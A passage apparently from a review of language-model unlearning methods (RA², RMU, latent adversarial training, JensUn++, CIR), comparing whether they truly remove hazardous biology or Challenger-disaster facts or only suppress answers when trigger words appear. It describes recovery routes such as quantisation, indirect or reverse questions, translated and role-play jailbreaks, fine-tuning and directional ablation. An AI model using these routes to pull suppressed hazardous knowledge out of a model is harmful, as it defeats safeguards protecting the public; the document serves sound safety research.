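| Version of RA² on Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the anchors | 29.3% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Away from the anchors | 29.5% | 57.1% | 24.0% |

The two models look the same on the usual benchmarks, but one fails completely when hazardous text comes first. False alarms evidently depend on where training moves activations, even when the amount of apparent forgetting is the same.

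None of this requires removing knowledge. A virology question whose activations look like ordinary encyclopedia text will get a wrong answer, regardless of what virology knowledge the later layers contain. Ling and colleagues tested for misses by putting a harmless question before the hazardous one, but the nearest thing to a recovery test in the main experiments is quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits and has undone other methods' unlearning. After quantisation, RA²'s biology score was between 29% and 30%. Directional ablation might not work well on RA² either, because the shift differs from token to token, but a failed ablation wouldn't mean that the facts were gone.

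Their results on the Harry Potter books in MUSE are weaker on privacy. MUSE's privacy score measures whether the forgotten books still look like training data. It is zero for a model that behaves like one retrained without the books, and negative if the books remain recognisable. RA² barely changed the score, which was −57.5 before unlearning and −58.0 after, compared with 0.15 for the retrained model. RMU did no better, at −61.9, while Hu and colleagues report −37.9 for SHRED.

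### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues proposed a targeted version of latent adversarial training (LAT) in 2024. Each training step searches for a small change to the activations that makes the unwanted behaviour more likely, then trains the model to avoid the behaviour despite that change. If RMU has built a detector, LAT should make it fire on activations that only resemble hazardous ones, and so cause more false alarms.

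Ling and colleagues measured the average log probability that Zephyr-7B gave to the full correct answer to an MMLU question that followed a WMDP example. It was −11.0 for the original model and −14.7 for RMU, but adding LAT to RMU lowered it to −95.4. With RA², it was −11.0, the same as the original. On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, adding LAT to RMU slightly raised accuracy on these questions.

The ten prompt changes that Jang and colleagues tried raised the biology score of RMU with LAT by less than two points. LAT may have made the detector more sensitive, so that it misses fewer reworded hazardous questions but is also triggered by more harmless ones. Neither study tried to cancel the suppression inside the model.

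### Capital letters and the Challenger disaster

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a trigger word in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 25 facts about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. When they trained the model with RMU on a narrow dataset, it reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", including one in a question about the letters of the word, but not to "challenger" in lower case. Losing knowledge of the disaster would not explain this sensitivity to capitalisation.

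They also built a broader dataset, SUITE. Its forget set adds reverse questions, which describe the event and ask for its name. Its retain set adds harmless questions that share words or sentence forms with the forget set, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep. Indirect questions, which avoid the name and need an extra step of reasoning, appear only in the tests. The table gives the share of the 25 facts that at least one phrasing still brought out:

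| Method | Narrow data: direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse | SUITE: direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 8% | 68% | 96% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RMU appeared to have forgotten nearly everything when the question used the shuttle's name. Without the name, often nothing triggered the suppression, and the model could answer. Better training data, which included reverse questions, hardly helped RMU but cut NPO's misses on reverse questions from 92% to zero. The forget set therefore shapes what NPO responds to, as we would expect if NPO had learned a detector. Training on reverse questions could also have weakened the facts themselves, and these scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

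Peleg and colleagues propose JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse questions about the forget set and to match the original model's output probabilities on everything else. It also trains the model to break off and refuse after the first few words of a correct answer, which should help against prompts that supply a template. The method rescales the forget loss during training so that neither it nor the loss on other data dominates.

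After unlearning four topics one after another with JensUn++, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model revealed 3% of the facts, and questions in French or Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks didn't raise that figure. It never answered the forget questions with gibberish, whereas the model trained with the method's predecessor, JensUn, did so 77% of the time. Accuracy on the harmless questions closest to the forgotten topics fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, so some false alarms or damage remain. When Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned the models on retain questions, the JensUn++ model that had unlearned all four topics at once revealed fewer facts than models trained with the other methods.

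That is unusually thorough behavioral testing. But JensUn++ deliberately trains models to refuse, and the refusal-trained model that Łucki and colleagues studied still computed many correct answers in its middle layers. Applying the logit lens and directional ablation to a JensUn++ model would be an easy way to check whether it does the same.

### Keeping shared features out of the update

The method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) is meant to stop training from using features that the whole subject shares. Training computes the update to a weight matrix from two vectors, the activations entering the matrix and the gradient at its output. CIR uses principal component analysis to find the common directions in each, and removes them before computing the update.

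Suppose an activation is (3, 0.5), where the first number is large on all biology text and the second is specific to one fact. CIR changes it to (0, 0.5) when computing the update, so the update no longer depends on whether the text is about biology. If RMU builds its detector from neurons that fire on the whole subject, CIR prevents it from using them that way.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* reports that, on WMDP facts in Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy after a recovery attack 30 times as much as circuit breaking did in biology and 6 times as much in cybersecurity, while disrupting general performance 30 times less. Such ratios depend heavily on how small the weaker method's effect is. Accuracy on four-option questions can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so if the comparison is in points of accuracy, circuit breaking lowered the post-attack biology score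 by at most 2.5 points.

Of the methods here, CIR comes closest to aiming at removal, and measuring accuracy after an attack is the right kind of test for removal. According to the paper, output scores are an unreliable guide during training because the probability of generating the harmful answer can keep falling after accuracy has reached chance, even when the unlearning isn't robust. The main results don't cover harmless questions that contain trigger words. CIR should do well on those if it does leave the subject's shared features alone.
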